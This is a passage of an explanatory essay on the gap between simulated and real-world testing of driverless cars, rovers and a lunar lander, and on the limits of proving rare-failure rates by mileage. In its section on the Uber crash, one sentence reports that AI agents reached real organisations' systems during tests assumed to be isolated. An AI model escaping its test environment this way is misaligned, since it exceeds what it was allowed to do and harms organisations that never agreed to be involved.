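On the harder layout, the simulator missed failures of the modular system and predicted failures of the end-to-end system that did not happen on the real car. To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers bypassed its depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs. The planner, the motors and the floor had not changed, so the failures must have come from perception. The system had detected some real obstacles too late, and the simulator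 missed this problem because its simulated sensor supplied ideal data.

The simulator got steering wrong as well as perception. When the researchers gave both cars the same steering commands, the simulated car turned left in a circle whose radius was 45% too small. This large error caused no wrong predictions once the planner had the true obstacle positions. Presumably a controller that keeps correcting its course can compensate for a steering error, but it can't avoid an undetected obstacle.

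One network does everything in the end-to-end system, so nobody can bypass perception. The evidence comes instead from tests that mix real and simulated elements. A real car given simulated images still failed every run on the harder layout, but with mixed-reality images it failed none. On a scale where identical images score 1, simulated pictures of the obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality pictures scored 0.93. The network had learned from real images and apparently could not handle the simulated ones.

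With simulated sensors, the modular system failed twice, but the car hit a different obstacle and left its lane in a different place than the real car did. In mixed reality, the car collided where the real car did, and its lane departures differed slightly in place and timing. Similar failure counts are therefore weak evidence that a test reproduces the failures that occur in the real world.

Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every setting, but it needs the physical car and a real room, so engineers lose much of the speed that made simulation attractive. The evidence for it is also limited to groups of three to eight runs with a model car. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated its errors, but they expect similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles.

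### Why the errors run in different directions

The results from the full-size car and the rover seem to conflict about which predictions to trust. Much of this conflict comes from the machines' different real-world failure rates. The car was unsafe in 6 of 23 track runs (26%), while the rover left the track in 43 of 60 (72%). When most real runs fail, even a mediocre simulator's failure predictions are likely to be right, and the same is true of its success predictions when most runs succeed.

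The rover's simulator caught 67% of the real failures (58 of 86) and raised a false alarm on 9% of the real successes (3 of 34). If it kept those rates but only 26% of real runs failed, as with the car, a predicted failure would be right 73% of the time and a predicted success 89% of the time. The simulator would be no better or worse than before, but the lower failure rate would make its predicted successes more reliable than its predicted failures, as they were for the car.

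The choice of test cases had a similar effect. Fremont and colleagues drew theirs from a scenario in which 98% of simulated cases were safe, and some of the safe cases they chose were far from any unsafe one. The rover's noise patterns all came from a search for patterns that disturb the steering. Those that left the simulated rover on its track were therefore failed attacks rather than typical driving, and it would not take much to make them succeed.

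The model car tests show that the match also depends on the subsystem under test. The modular system looked safer in simulation than it was because the simulated depth sensor was too good, while the end-to-end system looked more dangerous than it was because the simulated camera was too unlike a real one. This pattern did not hold in the second room, where the end-to-end system failed every real run and no simulated one. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's unchanging visuals hid how different the new room looked.

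Simulation errors are hard to correct when the simulator overstates the risk of failure in one room and understates it in the next. Engineers can allow for uncertain brakes by assuming weak ones, but they have no similarly safe assumption for these errors.

### What a predicted failure means when failures are rare

In all of these experiments the machines failed often, because the researchers had set out to make them fail. In normal use failures should be rare, and then a predicted failure means much less. Suppose that one real case in 1,000 fails and that the rover simulator's error rates still apply. If p is the share of real cases that fail, s the share of failures that the simulator catches and f its false-alarm rate, then the probability that a predicted failure is right is

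sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

With p = 0.001, s = 0.674 and f = 0.088, this comes to about 0.8%. The counts for 100,000 cases show why.

| | Real failure | No real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicts failure | 67 | 8,815 |
| Simulation predicts success | 33 | 91,085 |

The simulator catches 67 of the 100 real failures, but it also raises 8,815 false alarms because safe cases far outnumber failures. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9% to about 0.07% for even half of the predicted failures to be real. Predicted successes are now right 99.96% of the time, up from 53%, even though the simulator still misses a third of the real failures.

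The rates in this calculation are rough because Sohail and colleagues tested equal numbers of simulated failures and successes on the real rover, whereas about 70% of the patterns from a typical search failed in simulation. Reweighting the results to match that share raises the proportion of failures caught to 82% and the false-alarm rate to 18%. About 0.5% of predicted failures would then occur, so the conclusion does not change. A more serious problem is that rates measured with deliberately harmful noise may not apply to ordinary driving at all.

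A simulator this inaccurate can still save work. An engineer who tested only the predicted failures would find a real one in about every 130 physical runs, instead of one in every 1,000. In the tests at GoMentum Station, about eight people needed half a day to set up and another half-day for around 25 runs, so the difference is worth having. The calculation supports using simulation to decide what to test physically. It does not support using simulation to decide that something needs no physical test, because the 33 missed failures would never reach the track. (For ways to search a simulator for failures efficiently, the accuracy of its predictions matters just as much.)

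### Are failures harder to simulate than normal driving?

The second form of the claim is that models predict failures less accurately than normal behaviour. Engineers can test this by comparing the simulator's accuracy on real failures with its accuracy on real successes. The tables list these two outcomes in separate columns.

For the full-size car, the simulator was right about 5 of the 6 unsafe track runs (83%) and 14 of the 17 safe ones (82%). For the rover, it was right about 67% of the failures and 91% of the successes, which seems to support the claim, but restoring the original balance of patterns, as before, brings both figures to 82%. The car's figures also depend on which cases were chosen, so these counts don't settle whether the claim is true.

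Measurements of how closely the simulated vehicle followed the real one's path support the claim more clearly. Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four track runs using the timings recorded on the track, then measured the greatest deviation between the real and simulated paths, on a scale where one unit is a metre or a second. The greatest deviation averaged 10.9 for the run that ended in a collision and between 5.1 and 5.9 for the three safe runs, though this difference is only suggestive because the sample includes just one failure.

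The model car's real and simulated paths differed by 0.31 to 0.53 m in the three settings where neither car ever failed, and by 1.37 to 3.73 m in the three where one of them did. The failure itself causes part of this increase, because a car that fails leaves its intended path, or stops following it, while the other drives on.

Mixed reality gives a fairer test because its failure counts matched the real ones in every setting. In mixed reality, the paths differed by 0.40 and 0.84 m in the two settings with failures, and by 0.15 to 0.30 m in the four without. So the model car behaved less predictably when it was failing, even in the most accurate kind of simulation. Only two settings had failures, however, so peculiarities of a room or layout could still explain the difference.

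### How often does anyone check?

Researchers seldom compare the outcomes of simulated and real-world tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving, of which 132 compared simulation with reality directly or in matched conditions. They counted 107 studies that measured sensor data or perception and 96 that measured driving behaviour such as speed or trajectory, but only 34 that reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Just eight reported whether the system passed its tests or how often it had to hand back control.

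A difference between simulated and real sensors or steering may or may not change the result of a test. The model car's steering was badly wrong in simulation with no visible consequences, while errors in its simulated camera images reversed the test result. To connect a discrepancy to a failure, researchers have to measure both, and only 61 of the 235 studies reported measurements of more than one type. The survey notes that even in those studies, the measurements alone do not establish that one caused the other. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so carmakers may have better unpublished comparisons.

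Engineers in industry describe similar problems. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving, at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees said that whether a simulator is accurate enough depends on what it is used to test. One that is good enough for testing a planner may be useless for testing perception, which they found particularly hard to simulate because of lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour. This fits the experiment with the model car, although the interviews provide opinions, not failure rates, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts.

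One interviewee pointed out that engineers usually have to shrink or convert a neural network before it will run on a vehicle's limited computer, and that the network may then behave differently from the version they tested. The model-car experiment could not have revealed this part of the reality gap, because its driving software ran on the same workstation in every kind of test.

Another interviewee, a system tester in China, described critical failures that happen only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. None of the nine interviewees knew of an effective general solution. To compare simulation with reality, engineers need to set up the same situation in both, and for these failures they do not yet know which situation to set up.

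## What kinds of failure do models leave out?

Engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure because it is rare or because nobody knows what causes it, and these are separate problems. A burst tyre on a motorway is rare, but everyone knows that tyres burst, so engineers can simulate one. They lack a good estimate of how often it will happen.

Unanticipated failures can happen often. In late 2025, Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks because its driverless taxis drove past stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, gives this figure. Nothing in the report suggests that Waymo expected this behaviour before it happened on the road.

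Ordinary testing and targeted simulation both miss failures that are rare and that engineers did not anticipate. Ordinary testing soon finds common failures, even unexpected ones. Targeted simulation can reproduce rare failures if someone has described them.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, covers "the safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. It addresses hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera cannot detect a person against a low sun. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 attributes its hazards to "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits on how well a component can perform. Avižienis and colleagues would also call these faults.

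The standard divides the situations a vehicle might meet into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person uses a marked crossing in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Low sun hides a person from the camera, and the engineers know it |
| Unknown | Nobody has tested a person in a carnival costume, but the car would stop | Nobody has considered a person carrying a large mirror, and the car would not stop |

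Engineers deal with known hazardous situations by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road testing, and can then address any they find. They cannot prove that they have found every hazardous situation, so the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

Two things complicate applying the areas to real accidents. Whether a hazard is unknown depends on who is assessing it, and one missing from a carmaker's analysis may be familiar to bus drivers. A known situation can also become unknown again, because a new software release can make a car behave differently in a situation that its makers had already tested.

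### Five kinds of omission

Knowing that a hazard was missing from a model does not tell an engineer how to repair the model. For that, it helps to sort omissions by what went wrong:

- A missing condition appears nowhere in the model. A simulator might contain no flooded roads.
- A false assumption concerns something the model does include, such as brakes that it takes to be stronger than they are.
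- An interaction between working parts produces a failure that nobody would find by checking the parts separately.
- A changed environment makes a model wrong that was right when engineers built it.
- A wrong requirement leads the system to do what its designers asked for, although they asked for the wrong thing.

One accident can involve several of these kinds of failure, but their remedies differ. Engineers can add a missing condition to the simulator, but more simulation won't correct a wrong requirement if the simulator counts the required behaviour as a success.

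Aviation provides some evidence about where omissions occur. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to an earlier step, checking that the requirements cover all the hazards. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. They say the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single fault in that sensor.

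They give no tally of accidents, and the pattern partly reflects how thoroughly the industry verifies its software. Once engineers have removed most mistakes of one kind, the remaining accidents must have other causes. Engineers have not yet done this for driverless cars, so accidents involving those cars might have a different mix of causes.

### A pedestrian outside a crossing

In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The crash involved both a missing condition and a false assumption. The accident report from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains why the software's repeated changes to her label contributed so much to the crash.

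The software predicted where an object would go from its recent track and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its old track. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but her label kept changing, and the software alternated between predicting that she would stay where she was and that she would travel along the next lane. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

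The car had enough room to stop. According to the NTSB, 3.9 seconds before impact it was about 74 m from the point of impact and travelling at 44.8 mph (20 m/s). Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within both limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 m to stop, not counting any delay in the software or the brakes.

The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but the omission was narrower than that. According to the same report, the software might predict a crossing away from a crosswalk for someone it had continually labelled a pedestrian. It could not do so for someone whose label kept changing, because the design relied on the false assumption that a new label meant a new object.

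Uber's emergency design also relied on the operator in the driver's seat. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second because Uber worried about false alarms. After that, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. The operator was supposed to take over, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the impact. Uber had previously removed a second operator from its test cars, and Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

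Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the experiments with the model car showed how misleading that assumption can be.

Uber could have foreseen this failure. Four signs on the central reservation told people not to cross there, which suggests that the city expected some to try, and a decorative brick pattern on the reservation looked like a path. The NTSB called the risk from the system's limitations "anticipated" and found that Uber had not managed it adequately. However, Uber had little warning from experience on the road. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and ten years of crash records for that stretch listed no pedestrian injuries.

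Assumptions about the test itself can also be false. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had reached real organisations' systems during tests that were assumed to be isolated.

### When the environment changes

In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon. Its report *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) says that the lander slowed to less than 1 m/s in an upright position, as planned, but was still about 5 km above the surface. Its software had estimated the altitude as zero. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell.

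The trouble had begun when the lander passed over the rim of a crater. The ground dropped by about 3 km, so the measured altitude rose sharply. The measurement was correct, but it differed greatly from the software's estimate. A filter treated such a large gap as a sign of a broken sensor, so the software ignored the sensor from then on.

SpaceNews reported that Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, described the filter as a way to make the control system more robust against a sensor failure. ispace's engineers had therefore considered failure, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that models contain only intended behaviour. Their precaution against one fault caused a different failure because they had assumed that only a broken sensor could produce a large gap, when flying over a cliff could also produce one.

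The cliff was on the route because ispace had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* says the company had come to find the new site, Atlas crater, more interesting. ispace acknowledged that its many landing simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the route.

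Spacecraft in orbit had mapped the Moon's terrain years earlier, so the rim was already known. With that filter and that route, the same failure would probably have happened on every attempt, so it was not rare in the usual sense. One simulation with accurate terrain might have revealed it, but more simulations of the old route would not have.

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights by having its cars treat them as four-way stops, though the cars sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. IoT Insider reported that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals during the power cut. Other cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights flashing, because so many had asked for confirmation at once that staff could not keep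 up.

A procedure can work for one car and fail for a fleet. Suppose, for example, that cars ask for confirmation at one dark signal in ten, and that staff can answer 60 requests an hour. If the fleet meets 100 dark signals an hour, staff receive ten requests and answer them easily. If it meets 1,000, they receive 100 requests, and the queue grows by 40 every hour. A test with one car and one dark signal would not reveal this backlog.

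Waiting cars also block each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school centre for internet research, some robotaxis were blocking others, and clearing them might be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Waymo said the power cut had exposed limits in procedures from its early deployment. Power cuts are familiar in any city, so Waymo could probably have planned for one. But its fleet had grown since it designed the procedures, so the omission may have mattered much less at first.

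### When the requirement is wrong

A car can perceive a hazard correctly and still respond badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow down for such water but not stop.

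Waymo did not publish the requirement behind this behaviour. If the requirement was to slow down for water, with no condition for stopping, then even a perfect proof that the software met it would not have helped. Waymo had clearly anticipated floods, since the car could detect them. While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain to exclude places and weather with a raised risk of floods on faster roads.

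The Cruise collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a more complicated example. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

After a collision, the taxi could make an emergency stop or pull over. In a post about the investigations, Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and therefore chosen to pull over. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The investigators found no broken hardware or software.

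Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the software had recently tracked a pedestrian beside the taxi and then lost track of her. He argues that it should not have moved the taxi again without at least a decision from the remote staff. Pulling over may be sensible after a minor knock from another car, but the requirement to do so did not include the condition that nobody could be under the taxi. When Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, it told NHTSA that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground.

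The taxi stopped when it did because of a more general safeguard. One wheel was spinning against the woman's legs, and the software detected that the taxi was not moving as it should. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check responded to a symptom that many causes could produce, including causes nobody had listed, so it worked without recognising that a person was trapped.

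Whether the accident was foreseeable depends on the part in question. An engineering report for Cruise concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Cruise employees used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking a pedestrian through such an impact.

Koopman uses figures from the same engineering report to argue against this. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with the two colliding, but it did not account for that possibility. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and braking at that moment would have prevented any contact. A different design might therefore have predicted the accident, although the taxi's existing software could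 not.

The dragging is easier to judge because it did not depend on how the woman came to be in the road. When a car has just hit someone, that person may be underneath it. The engineering report acknowledges that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without looking.

### Parts that each work

Waymo's school-bus recall is the clearest case of a failure caused by an interaction between old and new software. Before August 2025, the software already had features that kept cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. That month, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The software could then classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and make the car drive on while the bus was still showing its flashing red lights or its stop arm.

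The older features had not caused this behaviour before the new release. Letting buses pass and trying to improve predictions are both reasonable. NHTSA's recall document lists no collisions from the behaviour, and Waymo updated all its cars by 17 November. Its engineers might have found the problem earlier by testing the new release beside a stopped school bus. But they would have had to repeat a test that older releases could pass, with no particular reason to think a change in prediction would affect the result.

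The sociologist Charles Perrow made such interactions famous in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody has time to step in. Small failures that would be harmless separately can then combine into a disaster. Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts and connections, as ispace's altitude filter did.

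The school-bus failures only partly fit Perrow's argument. The accidents he describes start with several small failures, but no part had broken in the school-bus cases. Those cases also kept happening, so engineers could study them. Perrow's theory fits the power cut better, because each delayed car could hold up others. Even so, the result was only a traffic jam, and Waymo could have reduced the risk with more staff or with cars that needed less help.

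Fixing an interaction may also be harder than explaining it. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether Waymo's school-bus remedy had worked. The regulator said that most of the incidents it was reviewing had occurred after November 2025, when the update was supposed to be complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The regulator has not reached a finding, but if the violations continued after a successful update, the interaction described in the recall was not the only cause.

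### Reasonable beliefs that turn out to be false

John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, thinks that some accidents would happen even if everyone did their job well. His 2011 article "737-Cabriolet" discusses an ageing Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988. Engineers had believed that a crack in the skin would turn when it reached a reinforcing strip, opening a flap that would release the cabin air safely. They had tests to support this belief. But in the old aircraft, many small cracks joined up along a row of rivets, and the skin tore straight past the strips.

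Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident that happens because a belief built into the design is false, although engineers had good reasons to hold it at the time. He argues that a test always differs from real service in countless ways, so engineers must judge which differences matter. They cannot test all of those judgements, so some false beliefs will survive even careful work.

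A single false belief is enough to cause an epistemic accident, whereas Perrow's explanation requires an unlucky combination of events. Downer therefore expects epistemic accidents to recur until engineers correct the belief. He also expects more of them in innovative technologies, where engineers have less experience to help them correct false beliefs. Both expectations are a concern for driverless cars.

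### Had anyone foreseen these failures?

An obvious objection to Downer is that many supposedly unforeseeable failures had been foreseen, but the people responsible had given them low priority. His own example is open to it. In its report on the Hawaii accident, the US safety board mainly blamed the airline's maintenance programme, which had missed failing joints and fatigue cracks.

The objection can mean that somebody foresaw a failure, or that somebody could have foreseen it with reasonable effort. The Tempe crash supports the stronger meaning, since Uber knew that its system was still in development and had limitations, and relied on an operator to make up for them. The NTSB found that the company rarely checked whether its operators were paying attention, although it could have. The published accounts of the ispace and school bus failures support only the weaker meaning. A simulation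 of the final route, or a repeated test beside a bus, could have revealed the problem, but there is no evidence that anyone had predicted it and been ignored.

Cases of cars entering closed motorway lanes don't fit neatly among either the failures that models capture or those they miss. On two days in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had made some changes. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated every driverless car by the end of June.

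The problem came back, with 11 more entries into closed lanes from 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating scope to reduce its cars' exposure to closures. California barred the cars from its motorways, and Waymo stopped using motorways nationwide and announced another recall. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events, which it attributed to unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

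By November Waymo knew about this kind of failure and seems to have taken it seriously, since it had twice restricted motorway driving and had changed its software. It apparently still misjudged when its cars would fail this way. This fits the second form of the claim, that models predict failures poorly even when they include them. The evidence is indirect, though, because Waymo has not published its simulations of closed lanes.

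A similar mistake may also recur across companies. Uber's software stopped using a woman's track whenever her label changed, and Cruise's lost track of a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Waymo's other recall of November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. The published account does not describe what the software did while the officer was hidden, so the resemblance may be superficial. Even so, after Uber's crash in Tempe, any developer could have foreseen the need to test whether its software still accounts for people its sensors have lost.

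Hindsight makes all these judgements less certain. Investigators start from an accident and look for the warning that would have prevented it, and they can usually find one. Before the accident, the engineers had to pick that warning out of many others that came to nothing. Accident reports also exist to recommend improvements, which favours preventable causes. Companies have the opposite incentive, because an accident that nobody could have foreseen is less embarrassing.

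Even with that allowance, the objection is stronger than Downer's argument in these cases. Crater rims, power cuts, floods, roadworks and pedestrians who cross between crossings are all familiar, and engineers did not need new science to include them. The closest match to Downer's account is ispace's belief that a large gap meant a broken sensor. That belief may have been reasonable for the original landing site, but ispace could have checked it when the site changed. Downer could still be right about other accidents, particularly those involving learned components, whose makers often cannot say what the components rely on.

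## Why can rare failures not simply be counted?

A fleet's crash record includes crashes from causes that nobody modelled, so counting failures seems to avoid the need to foresee their causes. Counting works well for minor crashes, but deaths are so rare that it requires an enormous number of miles.

### How many miles without a failure?

Suppose that each mile is an independent trial and that a car fails in any given mile with probability p. It then has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of driving n miles without a failure. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, an engineer needs a record so long that a car with rate p would have at most a 5% chance of matching it:

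(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top line is about −3, and for small p the bottom line is about −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

The 95% describes how often the method would avoid misleading its users, not the chance that this particular car is safe enough.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, applied the formula to American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, the formula requires 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. The requirement changes with the death rate. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, and at 1.4 the requirement drops to 214 million miles.

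Those figures assume a perfect record. One death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive, allowing for some deaths, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers. The distance is 11 billion miles if the cars' true death rate is 20% lower, and 215 billion if it is only 5% lower. A car that is far safer than a human driver needs far fewer miles. If its death rate is 80% lower, it has about an 87% chance of passing the 578-million-mile test, which allows at most two deaths.

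Counting is practical when failures are more common or the target is less strict. Kalra and Paddock's bound for reported injuries is only 3.9 million miles. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives one failure per 10,000 items as a threshold for deploying robots that handle objects. A robot could show that it meets this threshold by handling 30,000 items without a failure, and a warehouse could arrange such a test. A test like this is impractical for airliners, which must meet a much stricter target.

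### The older argument about software

Long before driverless taxis faced this problem, Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish the failure rates expected of flight software in any reasonable time. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program that vote on the result. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail together far less often. But programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so engineers cannot multiply the rates. They would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing a single ultra-reliable program.

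Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose that engineers know nothing in advance about a program's failure rate, treat all rates as equally likely, and then watch it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it runs for a further s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half, so a year of perfect operation gives only an even chance of a second perfect year. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that good design practice and experience with similar products should count for something, but doubted that anyone could show they were worth several factors of ten.

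### What driverless cars have shown so far

In 2016, the largest driverless programme had test-driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The total at the end of March was just over 220 million, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), so the fleet added about 50 million miles in three months.

Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows some of these comparisons, with the expected and actual numbers of serious crashes calculated from Waymo's published percentage and difference.

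| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Airbag deployed, head-on | 13 | 9 | Not significant |
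| Airbag deployed, secondary crash | 30 | 19 | Not significant |
| Serious injury or death, all types | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |

On ordinary streets in these cities, the record is long enough to show how the fleet compares with human drivers for most common kinds of injury crash. It is too short for head-on crashes, because a fleet with the human rate would have nine or fewer of them about one time in six by chance.

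Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined the crash reports that companies filed with the US government from July 2021 to December 2024. Counting only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, they found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer per mile than people did. The cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, which helps to explain the modest figure for such crashes in the table. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that an insurance comparison over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo cars than for drivers in general, and 90%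 fewer than for people driving recent models.

Driverless cars often travel empty, which explains some of the difference in injuries. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, calculated that this accounts for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in the share that injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with a deployed airbag are also down by 82%.

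All these rates are Waymo's. It is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so nobody outside the other companies can calculate theirs. Jang worked around this by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. But 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison were Waymo's, and the mix cannot show whether any fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

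Waymo includes deaths under "serious injury or worse" and says it has not driven enough miles to compare them separately. If none of the three or so crashes in that category was fatal, the 95% upper limit on the fleet's rate would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly the national death rate. If one was fatal, the limit would be about 1.7. The national rate is only a rough benchmark because it covers motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

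Waymo uses simulation to gather evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These were all crashes that human drivers had caused or failed to avoid, so the simulation tests whether the software repeats human mistakes, but reveals little about fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

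Waymo's safety record limits what anyone can conclude from the failures that models leave out. Its engineers missed several such failures, yet its cars injure people much less often than human drivers do. But that comparison excludes motorways and counts only crashes, so it omits the incidents in which Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone.

### What breaks the calculation

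The failure-free bound assumes that the failure rate is a fixed property of the car. He and colleagues instead define the rate as an average over all the situations the car might meet, weighted by how often they occur. This average depends on how the car behaves and where it drives, and both keep changing.

A software update may change the car's behaviour in any situation, so strictly speaking, each release is a new system with no record. If Waymo released new software every three months and restarted its count each time, 50 million miles without a death in those three months would only show that the death rate was below about six per 100 million miles. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases. It says that dividing them would leave too few for comparison, and that recent miles outweigh older ones because the fleet has grown. Pooling is reasonable if updates mostly improve the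 car's behaviour or leave it unchanged, but the school-bus recall concerned an update that made it worse.

Moving to a new city changes the share of miles a car drives in each condition, and so its overall failure rate. Suppose a car kills someone once per 100 million miles on clear roads and 100 times as often in snow. In a city where 0.1% of miles are snowy, its overall rate is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Where 5% are snowy, the rate is almost 6 with the same software. Waymo acknowledges that its cities get no appreciable snow. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (Thomas, 2016), posted to a system-safety mailing list, adds to a summary of the RAND figures the missing condition that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

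Success in a hard city may not carry over to an easier one. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available driving programs and found that most could pass a harder test and then fail an easier version of it. Early results from a new city may also be too sparse to use. The IIHS study found 4% more crashes than for human drivers in Austin, but the sample was small (Carrier Management, 2026). Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes, though that is a different measure.

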